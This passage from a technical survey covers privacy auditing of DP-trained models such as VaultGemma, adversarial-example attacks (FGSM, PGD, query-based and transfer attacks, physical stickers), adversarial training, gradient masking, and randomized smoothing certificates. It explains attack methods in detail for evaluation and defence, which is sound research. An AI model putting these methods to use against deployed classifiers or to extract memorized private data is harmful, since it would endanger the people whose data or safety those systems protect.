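The 7.6% is also consistent with the privacy guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Google's dataset can include a document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. The web contains many more copies of popular texts. Since k copies multiply ε by k, a passage that occurs in seven sequences has an ε of 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million.

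In one of the study's examples, VaultGemma received the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of 40 characters that looks random, and produced the second half correctly. Twenty such characters have about 10²⁴ possible values, so the model can't have guessed them. If the hash had been in seven training sequences, the guarantee would have limited the chance of a correct completion to about 0.002%. The limit rises to 46% for twelve sequences and disappears at thirteen. If Google implemented DP-SGD correctly, the hash was therefore probably in about a dozen training sequences or more.

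Google has not released the training data, so Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that VaultGemma was trained on the sequences they tested. They also did not measure how often the model completes comparable text it cannot have seen. The hash is strong evidence of memorization, but some of the other completions may be ordinary prediction.

Their second experiment is much weaker. They sent 200 queries of the form "Email address of {name} is" and found that two of the answers matched real people. The queries combined six templates with ten common first names, so there were only 60 different prompts, and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt in this setting. Work addresses also follow predictable patterns, so a model may produce a real one by chance. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the two matches are not calibrated evidence of memorization.

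### Choosing the privacy unit

A sequence was a convenient privacy unit for Google because web text rarely comes with a record of whom it concerns. But sequences rarely correspond to individual people, because Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. A sequence may therefore contain text about several people, and hundreds of sequences may come from one person's blog.

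Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially hasn't learned facts that occur in only one sequence, but can generally supply facts that occur in many. They recommend user-level privacy wherever developers can tell which data belongs to which user, as the hospital can with its letters. If the hospital instead applied privacy to each sequence, as Google did, a patient whose letters fill four sequences would have an ε of 8 rather than 2.

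### Audits

A privacy proof applies to an algorithm, but the program that implements it may differ from that algorithm. Auditors therefore attack the trained model and compare the result with the guarantee. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) gives two reasons to audit: to check that the guarantee holds in practice, and to estimate how much the model actually leaks.

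Solving the membership bound TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If an attack finds 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(50), or about 3.9. A developer's claim of ε = 2 would therefore be wrong.

The auditor has to estimate both rates from a limited number of trials. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with a record and 1,000 without it, and the attack classifies the record as a member for 50 models in the first group and 1 in the second. The observed rates are 5% and 0.1%, but with 95% confidence for each, the auditor can conclude only that the TPR is at least 3.9% and the FPR is at most 0.47%. The lower bound on ε then falls from 3.9 to about 2.1. Even if the attack made no mistakes in these 2,000 trials, the auditor could show only that ε is at least 5.8. To show that ε is at least 8, the auditor would have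 to train about 9,000 models without the record.

Training a large model thousands of times is impractical, so auditors have looked for ways to use a single training run. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) traces this development. The auditor creates many canaries, artificial records used only for the test, and flips a coin for each one to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries the model was trained on, so one run yields many guesses.

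One-run audits take little compute but often detect little leakage. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports such an audit of image classifiers with a proven ε of 8. The audit's lower bound on ε was only about 0.15 with random images as canaries, and rose to about 0.39 with canaries optimized for detection.

Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* that more powerful audits in earlier studies found lower bounds within about 30% of the proven value. In some of these audits the attacker could choose the canary's gradient, which no outsider can do, but others used only the final model. The standard analysis therefore can't overstate the leakage by much in those settings. Google's users and the hospital's may still face a much smaller risk, because attackers there cannot plant such canaries.

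Modi and colleagues then built a version of DP-SGD that scores each example during training, based on that example and the current private model, and leaves out the most unusual ones. They prove that this filter does not weaken the original guarantee. In their tests, audits of the filtered version gave a lower bound on privacy loss close to zero, and the model lost little accuracy.

Auditors usually plant mislabelled or strange images, which such a filter can recognize. Modi and colleagues acknowledge that their result could mean either that filtered training leaks less than its proof allows or that existing audits miss some leakage. A low audit result is the same kind of evidence that supports any empirical defence, so the hospital should not report it in place of the proven ε.

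Audits have been most useful for finding programming errors. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, tested 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affect their guarantees. The libraries included Opacus, Meta's software for DP-SGD, though most of what such libraries offer is not neural network training. Their method looks inside the program:

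1. The tester runs the program on a dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise.
2. The tester runs it again on a neighbouring dataset, but replaces the output of each noisy step with the recorded one.
3. If anything outside the noisy steps still differs between the two runs, data has leaked past the noise.
4. The tester also compares the inputs to each noisy step. If they differ by more than the program assumes, it adds too little noise.

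The errors included wrong assumptions about how much one record can change a result, and decisions in the code that depended on the private data. Such mistakes can look harmless. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) distinguishes versions of DP-SGD by how they scale the noisy sum of gradients. The original version divides this sum by the expected batch size, which is the same with or without a given record. If a programmer divides by the actual batch size instead, each record changes the divisor, and the usual privacy proof no longer applies.

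### Whether an ε of 8 is worth having

Many developers accept an ε of 8 or more because smaller values reduce accuracy too much. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy Modi and colleagues cite from work up to 2022 is about 60% at ε ≈ 1 and just over 80% at ε ≈ 8. Non-private models exceed 99%. Modi and colleagues doubt that a worst-case guarantee at ε = 8 means much.

Critics of large ε values can point out that ε = 8 on its own allows an almost perfect membership inference attack. Defenders can respond that real attacks usually do much worse than the bound allows. In *LLM-CEG*, Mivule (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on synthetic clinical records and found that DP-SGD reduced a membership attacker's advantage over guessing by 71.5%. The attack did about equally well at ε values of 0.5, 2 and 8, but the study tested only one attack on a tiny dataset, and a stronger attack might have shown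 a difference between these values.

Noise can be too small to protect training data even in practice. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) tested a language model trained with a noise multiplier of about 0.004, low enough to match the loss of non-private training. Well-designed canaries still revealed memorization. Even under the more realistic of the paper's two assumptions about how often an example takes part in training, the proven μ was about 572, too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

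An ε of 8 is therefore useful for protecting the random code in a letter, but not the lung clinic's X-rays, unless the full trade-off curve gives a much better limit than ε alone. Even at this ε, private training can keep a model from learning new material. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, at ε = 8, it learned nothing measurable about new AI topics. It scored 31.6% on them, compared with 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after non-private fine-tuning.

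### Whether private fine-tuning deserves the name

Most developers who use differential privacy start from a model that somebody else pretrained on web text without it. For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a pretrained code-completion model on private code. Private fine-tuning is much cheaper than private pretraining and usually produces a better model.

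The *VaultGemma* report, citing a 2024 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, objects that calling a model private when only its fine-tuning was private creates a false sense of security. The model may already have memorized personal data from the web during pretraining, and private fine-tuning doesn't remove it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can try to extract that data.

In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk about Google's software for private training, Sinha (2026) defines the aim more narrowly, as protecting a particular fine-tuning dataset against extraction. The hospital's letters have never been on the web, so if it privately fine-tunes a public model on them, its patients get the full guarantee for those letters, whatever the model learned before. The guarantee does not cover people whose data was in the pretraining text.

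The argument for the hospital depends on its private data not overlapping with the model's pretraining data. Ramesh and colleagues chose articles written after GPT-J's training data ended because an overlap would have invalidated the guarantee and inflated the model's scores. Few developers can check for overlap, since most companies do not publish their pretraining data. That data might already include, for example, a letter that a patient posted on a forum.

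It is therefore fair to call the fine-tuning private, but not the model. A developer can make the claim accurate by stating which data the guarantee covers and what the privacy unit is. Even VaultGemma needs a small qualification of this kind, because Google reused a tokenizer (the component that divides text into tokens) that it had built without differential privacy.

### Whether the loss of utility is inherent

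In its model card, Google calls the trade-off between privacy and utility inherent, but in its technical report it expects further research to narrow the gap. Both statements can be right because the utility losses have several causes.

Part of the loss follows from the definition of differential privacy. Suppose a fact occurs in only one training sequence, and a model trained without that sequence would answer a question about it correctly 0.1% of the time. At ε = 2, training on the sequence can raise this to at most 0.74%, and this limit applies to any algorithm with the same guarantee. This probably explains some of VaultGemma's poor result on TriviaQA.

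However, models trained with DP-SGD also fail to learn facts that the guarantee doesn't protect. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, and varied how often each fact occurred. At ε = 30, the model learned only facts that occurred 60 times per epoch. At ε = 13 or less, it learned none of them, even after 900 exposures. The guarantee covers a single copy of a fact, so it doesn't prevent a model from learning a fact that appears 60 times in the data. DP-SGD's noise caused this loss. The experiment used only 30 facts and a small model, so its thresholds won't carry over to VaultGemma.

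Ertan and van Dijk proved that DP-SGD needs a minimum amount of noise to protect against an adversary who sees every update. For a training run as long as VaultGemma's, the minimum noise multiplier is about 0.2, and Google used about three times that, though the comparison is rough because the exact threshold applies to a single shuffled pass. The theorem limits the noise multiplier, but accuracy depends largely on the noise relative to the batch size. Google spread the noise over half a million sequences per step. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays can't have more than 10,000 in a batch, so it will lose more accuracy than Google did at the same ε unless it starts from a pretrained model.

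Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed adversary rather than to DP-SGD itself. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) makes a similar argument about language models. DP-SGD protects the weights, but most companies let users see only the model's outputs, so a method that protects only the outputs might reduce performance less. Such a method would not have helped Google, which published VaultGemma's weights. It could suit the hospital's online service if the weights stay secret and the guarantee accounts for every query.

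In rare cases, private training improves a model. Mivule's private models predicted general text better than the non-private one, with a perplexity (an error measure where lower is better) of about 120 rather than 180. But the non-private model was badly overfitted to its small dataset, and ordinary methods of reducing overfitting might have helped as much.

According to Modi and colleagues, a decade of research has not produced a general algorithm with a better balance between proven privacy and accuracy than DP-SGD.

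## How small input changes make a classifier err

To find an adversarial example for one of the hospital's X-rays, an attacker solves a constrained maximization problem. Let x be the X-ray, y its correct class and L the classifier's loss. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

maximize L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 norm. It is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. Every pixel of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives x + δ a class other than y. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of the field, distinguishes this error-generic attack from an error-specific one, which aims for a particular wrong class. For example, an attacker who needs the answer "healthy" minimizes the loss for that class instead.

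Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients in this way against several common types of classifier in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013). *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* describes one of their examples, an image that people clearly saw as a 3 but a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, classified as a 7. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues fooled deep neural networks with changes that people could hardly see. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different images. A good explanation of adversarial examples has to cover both how small the changes are and their transfer between networks.

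### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, because each pixel has three colours. Suppose the values run from 0 to 1, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and the attacker changes every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file. If the attacker raises the values with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, the score rises by

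150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

In a classifier with two classes, this is enough to raise the probability of one class from 5% to 95%.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect because their effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker picks each direction by coin flip, the score typically moves by about 0.015. A classifier can therefore cope well with a noisy camera and still fail on a deliberate change no larger than the noise.

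Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear around any given image that small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the output. Their main evidence was a one-step attack based on this idea, which made one network misclassify 89.4% of altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. However, the attack changed pixels by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which is easy to see.

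*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that networks are linear near an image. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and the study computed exactly where the pieces begin and end along a straight line through an image. An image and its adversarial version lay on different pieces, and the line towards the adversarial version crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. This refutes the claim that networks are exactly linear near an image. The study concludes that it also refutes the linear explanation of adversarial examples, but a function with many bends can still rise steadily overall, in which case many tiny changes can add up.

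### Patterns that are useful but fragile

Ilyas and colleagues proposed a rival explanation in 2019. They argued that classifiers learn patterns that people don't notice, which do predict the class but which a tiny change can reverse. In their best-known experiment, they altered each image slightly so that a classifier mistook it for another class, then labelled it with that class. They trained a new classifier on these images alone. Almost every label looked wrong to a person, yet the new classifier did much better than chance on ordinary images with correct labels. The tiny changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the wrong class.

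This account explains transfer well, since two networks that learn the same task from different images are likely to find the same patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) supports it further. A single network's perturbation usually looks like noise, but when the researchers averaged the perturbations that many networks produced for one image, recognizable shapes appeared, such as parts of a frog. They acknowledge that other factors may contribute.

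Useful patterns can't be the whole explanation, because *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives theoretical reasons to expect adversarial examples in most networks of a common type, whatever they have learned. The linear and useful-pattern accounts are probably both partly right. The first concerns how changes too small to see can have a large effect on the output, and the second concerns why particular changes affect many networks in the same way.

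### From a gradient to an adversarial example

The one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and sets

δ = ε · sign(∇L).

The attack adds ε to each pixel whose increase would raise the loss and subtracts ε from each pixel whose increase would lower it, so it uses only the sign of the gradient, not its size. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change, so if the loss were linear, changing every pixel by the full ε in this way would be the best possible attack.

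Since the loss is not linear, the gradient can point in a different direction after a small move. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes several smaller steps:

1. The attacker starts from the original image or from a random point within the limit.
2. The attacker computes the gradient at the current image.
3. The attacker moves every pixel by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
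4. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the attacker moves it back to the limit. This is the projection. Pixels below 0 or above 1 also go back into that range.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4, often from several starting points, and keeps the image with the highest loss.

An image with only two pixels shows the difference between the two attacks. Suppose a classifier computes the score

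s = 10x₁ + 200(x₂ − 0.45)² − 4.2

and answers "healthy" if s is positive and "pneumonia" if it is negative. The original image is (0.50, 0.50), a healthy lung with a score of 1.3. The attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. Raising the loss here means lowering the score.

At the original image, the score rises by 10 per unit of x₁ and by 20 per unit of x₂. FGSM therefore lowers both pixels by the full 0.1, to (0.40, 0.40). The score falls to 0.3, but the classifier still outputs "healthy". The table shows PGD with steps of 0.04.

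| Step | Image | Score | Probability of "healthy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | 1.30 | 79% |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.46) | 0.42 | 60% |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.18 | 54% |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.46) | −0.18 | 46% |

After the second step x₂ is below 0.45, so lowering it further would raise the score. PGD recomputes the gradient and moves x₂ back up. The third step would also take x₁ to 0.38, outside the limit, so the projection returns it to 0.40. The classifier now outputs "pneumonia".

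PGD can also miss adversarial examples. Suppose all of this classifier's scores were 0.19 higher. PGD with steps of 0.04 would then move x₂ back and forth between 0.42 and 0.46 forever, and the score would never fall below 0.01. But the image (0.40, 0.45) would have a score of −0.01, so it is an adversarial example that PGD missed. In this case, PGD would find one with smaller steps. One can check the whole square of allowed images when there are only two pixels, but this is impossible for an image with 150,528 values.

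### Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who uses the hospital's online service can estimate gradients from the probabilities it returns, though they can't compute them directly. In the two-pixel example, the attacker queries (0.51, 0.50) and (0.49, 0.50) and converts the probabilities back to scores, 1.4 and 1.2. The difference of 0.2 over a distance of 0.02 gives the correct slope for x₁, 10. Two more queries give the slope for x₂.

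Estimating a single gradient for the colour image would take 301,056 queries, at two per value. Attackers instead change all the pixels at once in a random direction, measure how the loss changes, and average the results over many directions. The estimate is rough, but an attack needs only a direction that raises the loss. If the service returns only the predicted class, the attacker can start from an image that the classifier already assigns to the wrong class and move it gradually towards the original, undoing any step that restores the correct class.

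Some attacks don't estimate a gradient. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, searched for images on which two classifiers disagreed, using only the classifiers' output probabilities. Their program generated 22 candidates at a time, scored them, and shifted the next batch towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. They made this practical by varying 130 settings of an image generator rather than individual pixels.

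A transfer attack requires even less interaction with the target. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar X-rays, runs PGD on it with full access to its weights, and uploads the result to the hospital's service. *Wild Patterns* notes that a substitute also helps against models without usable gradients, such as decision trees. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found single changes that each fooled a network on most natural images and also worked well on other networks. An attacker could prepare such a change once and add it to any number of images.

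### Adversarial training

The most successful empirical defence is to train on adversarial examples. Ordinary training looks for weights θ with a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image, which makes it a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ).

For each batch, the program runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. The attacks therefore change as the model changes. Madry and colleagues established this form of adversarial training in 2017.

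The inner maximization makes training slow. Each PGD step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training with ten PGD steps takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a range of 3 to 30 times. PGD also finds only an approximate maximum, so a low loss on every attacked training image doesn't prove that the model has no other adversarial examples.

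Adversarially trained models usually have lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 184 of them with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of small photographs but 100 classes. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the average loss was 8.5 points. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for about half the models, and counting only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 loss to 14.0 points. The true ImageNet loss may be higher than 8.5 points, because many of the ordinary models were trained with an older recipe than the best one available.

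The account based on fragile patterns predicts this kind of loss, since a model that can no longer rely on such patterns loses real information. More data reduces the loss. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained one model on CIFAR-10's own images and others on a mixture of those and images from a diffusion model. The model trained on the original images alone reached 77.2% accuracy on clean images and 56.9% under a PGD attack, while training with nine generated images for every real one gave 94.4% and 73.8%. A hospital with 10,000 X-rays is closer to the first case, and would need a generator of realistic X-rays to reach the second.

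If adversarial training only removed patterns that people can't see, the resulting models should judge images much as people do, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) cites earlier findings in its favor, that the perturbations that fool such models make more sense to people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which two adversarially trained models disagreed, and had 60 people choose between the two models' answers. Each of the four models tested agreed with individual participants about half the time, whereas the majority view of the other participants predicted their answers about 86% of the time.

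The two models' average agreement with participants had to be 50%, because exactly one of them agreed with a given participant on each image. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Adversarially trained models have thus learned some of the categories people use, but their boundaries between categories still differ from people's.

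### How gradient masking made weak defences look strong

A defence can defeat PGD without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose the two-pixel classifier rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before it computes the score. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero and PGD stays at its starting point. A developer who tested only PGD would report perfect robustness. But an attacker can run PGD on the classifier without the rounding and get (0.40, 0.46), as before. The defended classifier rounds this to (0.40, 0.45), which has a score of −0.2, and outputs "pneumonia".

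This is called gradient masking. Rounding can cause it, as can random changes to the input, because each gradient then reflects only one random draw. Networks whose outputs are so extreme that the gradient nearly vanishes also cause it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a 2018 re-evaluation, found workarounds for each of these causes. The researchers replaced steps like rounding with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and averaged gradients over many random draws. The 2020 re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues showed that testers still have to adapt such workarounds to each new defence.

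A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is one warning sign. An attacker who knows the weights can always ignore them, so knowing them should never make an attack weaker. *Auto-ART* (2026), a program for testing robustness, checks for large differences between the two attacks' results before it runs the full evaluation.

Researchers now usually test new defences with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein introduced in 2020. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists each model's robust accuracy, which is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under AutoAttack. One defence from 2020 that had passed peer review at ICLR is listed with 93.79% accuracy on unaltered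 images and 0.26% robust accuracy.

AutoAttack can be fooled too, and RobustBench records a lower score when somebody finds a better attack:

| Defence | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack | Best known attack | What the better attack did |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | 18.50% | 7.40% | Ran Square Attack from many more starting points |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | Transferred adversarial examples from the model it was built on |
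| MeanSparse (largest version) | 75.28% | 73.10% | Approximated a step that hinders gradients |

Bunzel, who ranks models by AutoAttack alone, names MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10. With the corrected score, it comes second.

Robust accuracy measured with attacks is an upper bound on the share of images that are safe, because a better attack can only lower it. Only a certificate can provide a lower bound. *INSIGHT* (2025), a study of programs that detect AI-generated images, makes the common mistake of calling the result of AutoAttack a lower bound.

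### The best robust accuracy so far

On CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow an ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. In April 2026, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million generated images, ranked first on RobustBench. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. Wu, Song and colleagues report a higher score, but they ran the test themselves. On ImageNet, the usual limit is 4/255, and the best published result is by Wang and colleagues, who also ran their own test.

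| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10, limit 8/255** | | |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| **ImageNet, limit 4/255** | | |
| Best earlier model in Wang and colleagues' comparison | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

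Much of the progress has come from scale. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web, using about 12 times the computation of the previous best model. To limit the computation, they trained mostly on small images with one or two PGD steps, and used full-size images and three steps only at the end. They estimated that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

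Training against one kind of change also helped somewhat against others. Wang and colleagues trained a model only against ℓ∞ changes, and it still classified 70.4% of images correctly under ℓ2 changes of up to 2 and 46.7% under ℓ1 changes of up to 75. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes in all pixels.

These results are much better than those from 2018, but even the best model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard fails under attack on about a fifth of the images it classifies correctly without one. The attacker can choose which X-ray to alter and can test many candidates on a substitute model first, so a robust accuracy of 74% does not mean that 74% of real attacks will fail.

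### Physical objects and multimodal models

An attacker who puts a sticker on an object, or builds the object itself, can't control the camera, so the change has to work from different distances and angles and in different light. Attackers achieve this by maximizing the average loss over many simulated views rather than the loss on one image. In 2017 Athalye and colleagues used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labeled a rifle from most angles. Newer attacks use objects designed to look natural to people as well. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 method by Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper for attacking object detectors, which are programs that locate and label the objects in a scene. The method searches an image generator's outputs for natural-looking patterns and doesn't need gradients.

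The robust accuracies in the table don't apply to such attacks. A sticker that covers 50 by 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image and changes each value by 0.5 has an ℓ∞ norm of 0.5, about 32 times the ImageNet limit of 4/255. Its ℓ2 norm is about 43, while changing every value in the image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 6. Adversarial training against faint changes to the whole image gives no particular reason to expect a classifier to withstand a strong change to a small part of it.

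Multimodal models, which process both images and text, inherit the weakness of their image component. Many build on CLIP, a model from OpenAI that learned to match images with captions and can sort images into classes it was never specifically trained on. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adversarially fine-tuned CLIP on images and captions from the web. Across a range of datasets, the model's average accuracy was 55.84% on clean images and 38.39% under attack, at a limit of 1/255. The accuracy under attack is much lower than the best ImageNet result at a limit four times as large, though the tasks differ and Wang and colleagues used far more computation.

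*Double Visual Defense* (2025) used adversarial training on images in both CLIP's pretraining and the later training of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. It reports better robustness than earlier models of this kind. People also write adversarial text to make language models behave in ways their developers did not intend.

Some recent scores for multimodal models are much higher. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 68.93% at a limit of 4/255 on photographs of cat and dog breeds. But to save computation, the researchers ran only AutoAttack's two versions of PGD and left out Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and could have revealed whether the defence was just masking gradients.

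## Randomized smoothing and the proof of its radius

Randomized smoothing can prove that an image is safe against changes up to a certain size. It takes any classifier f, the base classifier, and builds a smoothed classifier g from it. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to predict after random noise changes every pixel:

g(x) = the class c for which Pr[f(x + z) = c] is highest.

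The noise z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ in each pixel, independently of the other pixels. The developer chooses σ once for all inputs. pA is the probability of the leading class and pB that of the runner-up. The letters ε and δ are again the privacy parameters, and v is the attacker's change, with ℓ2 norm r.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a grey X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 norm of 112, while the proofs cover changes with a norm of about 2 at most. This works because the noise spreads over 50,176 dimensions. Along the direction of the attacker's change, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5, so a change of length 0.5 moves the image by one standard deviation.

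### Pixels in place of records

An early proof of robustness for a randomized classifier came from privacy research. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) introduced PixelDP, which treats an image as a database and its pixels as the records. Two images are neighbours if the distance between them is at most r. A randomized classifier satisfies this form of differential privacy if swapping an image for a neighbour changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. This limits the effect of small changes to an input but does not protect the training data.

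PixelDP's classifier returns a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The program averages the scores over many draws of noise and predicts the class with the highest average. Differential privacy limits the probability that a score exceeds any given threshold, and the average score is the sum (strictly, the integral) of these probabilities over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The averages therefore obey the same inequality:

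average score for x ≤ e^ε · (average score for a neighbour of x) + δ.

A vote share is also an average score, with a score of 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others, so pA and pB can stand for either. After the attacker's change, the leading class has an average of at least (pA − δ)/e^ε, and any other class has at most e^ε · pB + δ. The prediction stays the same if the first number is larger than the second, which is true whenever

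pA > e^(2ε) · pB + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

For example, suppose the noise gives ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01 for changes of up to a certain length, and the runner-up has 20% of the votes. The leading class then needs more than 57%.

To use the condition, the developer has to know which ε and δ the noise provides. Lecuyer and colleagues take a standard formula from privacy research, which holds for ε up to 1:

σ = r · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

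For a given σ and pair of averages, the program looks for the largest r that satisfies both the formula and the condition. It can try many values of ε and δ to maximize r. Unlike in private training, δ doesn't have to be tiny. Here it only loosens the inequality, so even a δ of several percent can be useful.

A developer can add the noise after an early layer of the network instead of to the image, as long as that layer can't make a small change in the image much larger. The noise has to grow in proportion to the layer's sensitivity, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change. Everything after the noise is post-processing and needs no further analysis, unless a connection carries clean data around the noise. Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise inside a small network that reproduces its input, and put that network in front of Google's large image classifier Inception.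 They reported the first certified defence that worked at the scale of ImageNet.

### The exact radius

PixelDP's bound is valid but smaller than it has to be. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the two class probabilities can support. They proved that g returns the same class for x + v as for x whenever the ℓ2 norm of v is below

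R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

With two classes, pB = 1 − pA, so the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). It doesn't include the number of pixels or the design of the network, so the theorem applies to any base classifier of any size.

The proof compares the noisy copies of the original image with the noisy copies of the altered one:

1. **The ratio of densities.** At any point y, divide the density of altered copies by the density of original copies. The result is exp(v·(y − x)/σ² − r²/(2σ²)), where v·(y − x) is large if y lies far from x in the direction of v. The ratio therefore depends only on how far y lies in that direction, and it rises with the distance.
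2. **The worst base classifier.** Let S be the set of images for which f predicts the leading class. The proof uses only that S contains a share pA of the original copies. For a given pA, the attacker benefits most if S contains as few of the altered copies as possible. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst S consists of the points with the lowest density ratio. If S left out a point with a low ratio and included one with a high ratio, one could swap small regions around them and reduce its share of altered copies without changing its share of original ones. The worst S is therefore a half-space, which means everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to v.
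3. **The leading class after the change.** Along v, the original copies have a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A half-space that contains a share pA of them has its boundary at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. The attacker moves the centre by r towards that boundary, so the leading class keeps at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).
4. **Any other class after the change.** The same argument in reverse shows that another class can have at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ).
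5. **The radius.** The leading class stays ahead if Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ is greater than Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ. Solving for r gives R.

The two-pixel classifier from the discussion of PGD labeled the image (0.50, 0.50) "healthy", but PGD changed the label to "pneumonia" by moving the image to (0.40, 0.46). With noise of σ = 0.1, the same classifier labels about 93% of the original image's noisy copies "healthy", so R = 0.1 · Φ⁻¹(0.93), or about 0.15. The adversarial image is only 0.11 away in the ℓ2 norm, so the smoothed classifier g, which returns the majority label, must still label it "healthy". The theorem guarantees that the base classifier labels at least 66% of the adversarial image's noisy copies "healthy", and the actual share is about 74%, even though it still labels the adversarial image itself "pneumonia".

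### Why the bound is tight

No proof can certify a radius larger than R from σ, pA and pB alone. For any change longer than R, Cohen and colleagues turn the worst case in their proof into an actual base classifier. They build it from two half-spaces, one for the leading class and one for the runner-up, so that it has exactly the given probabilities at x. Its smoothed version no longer returns the leading class after the change.

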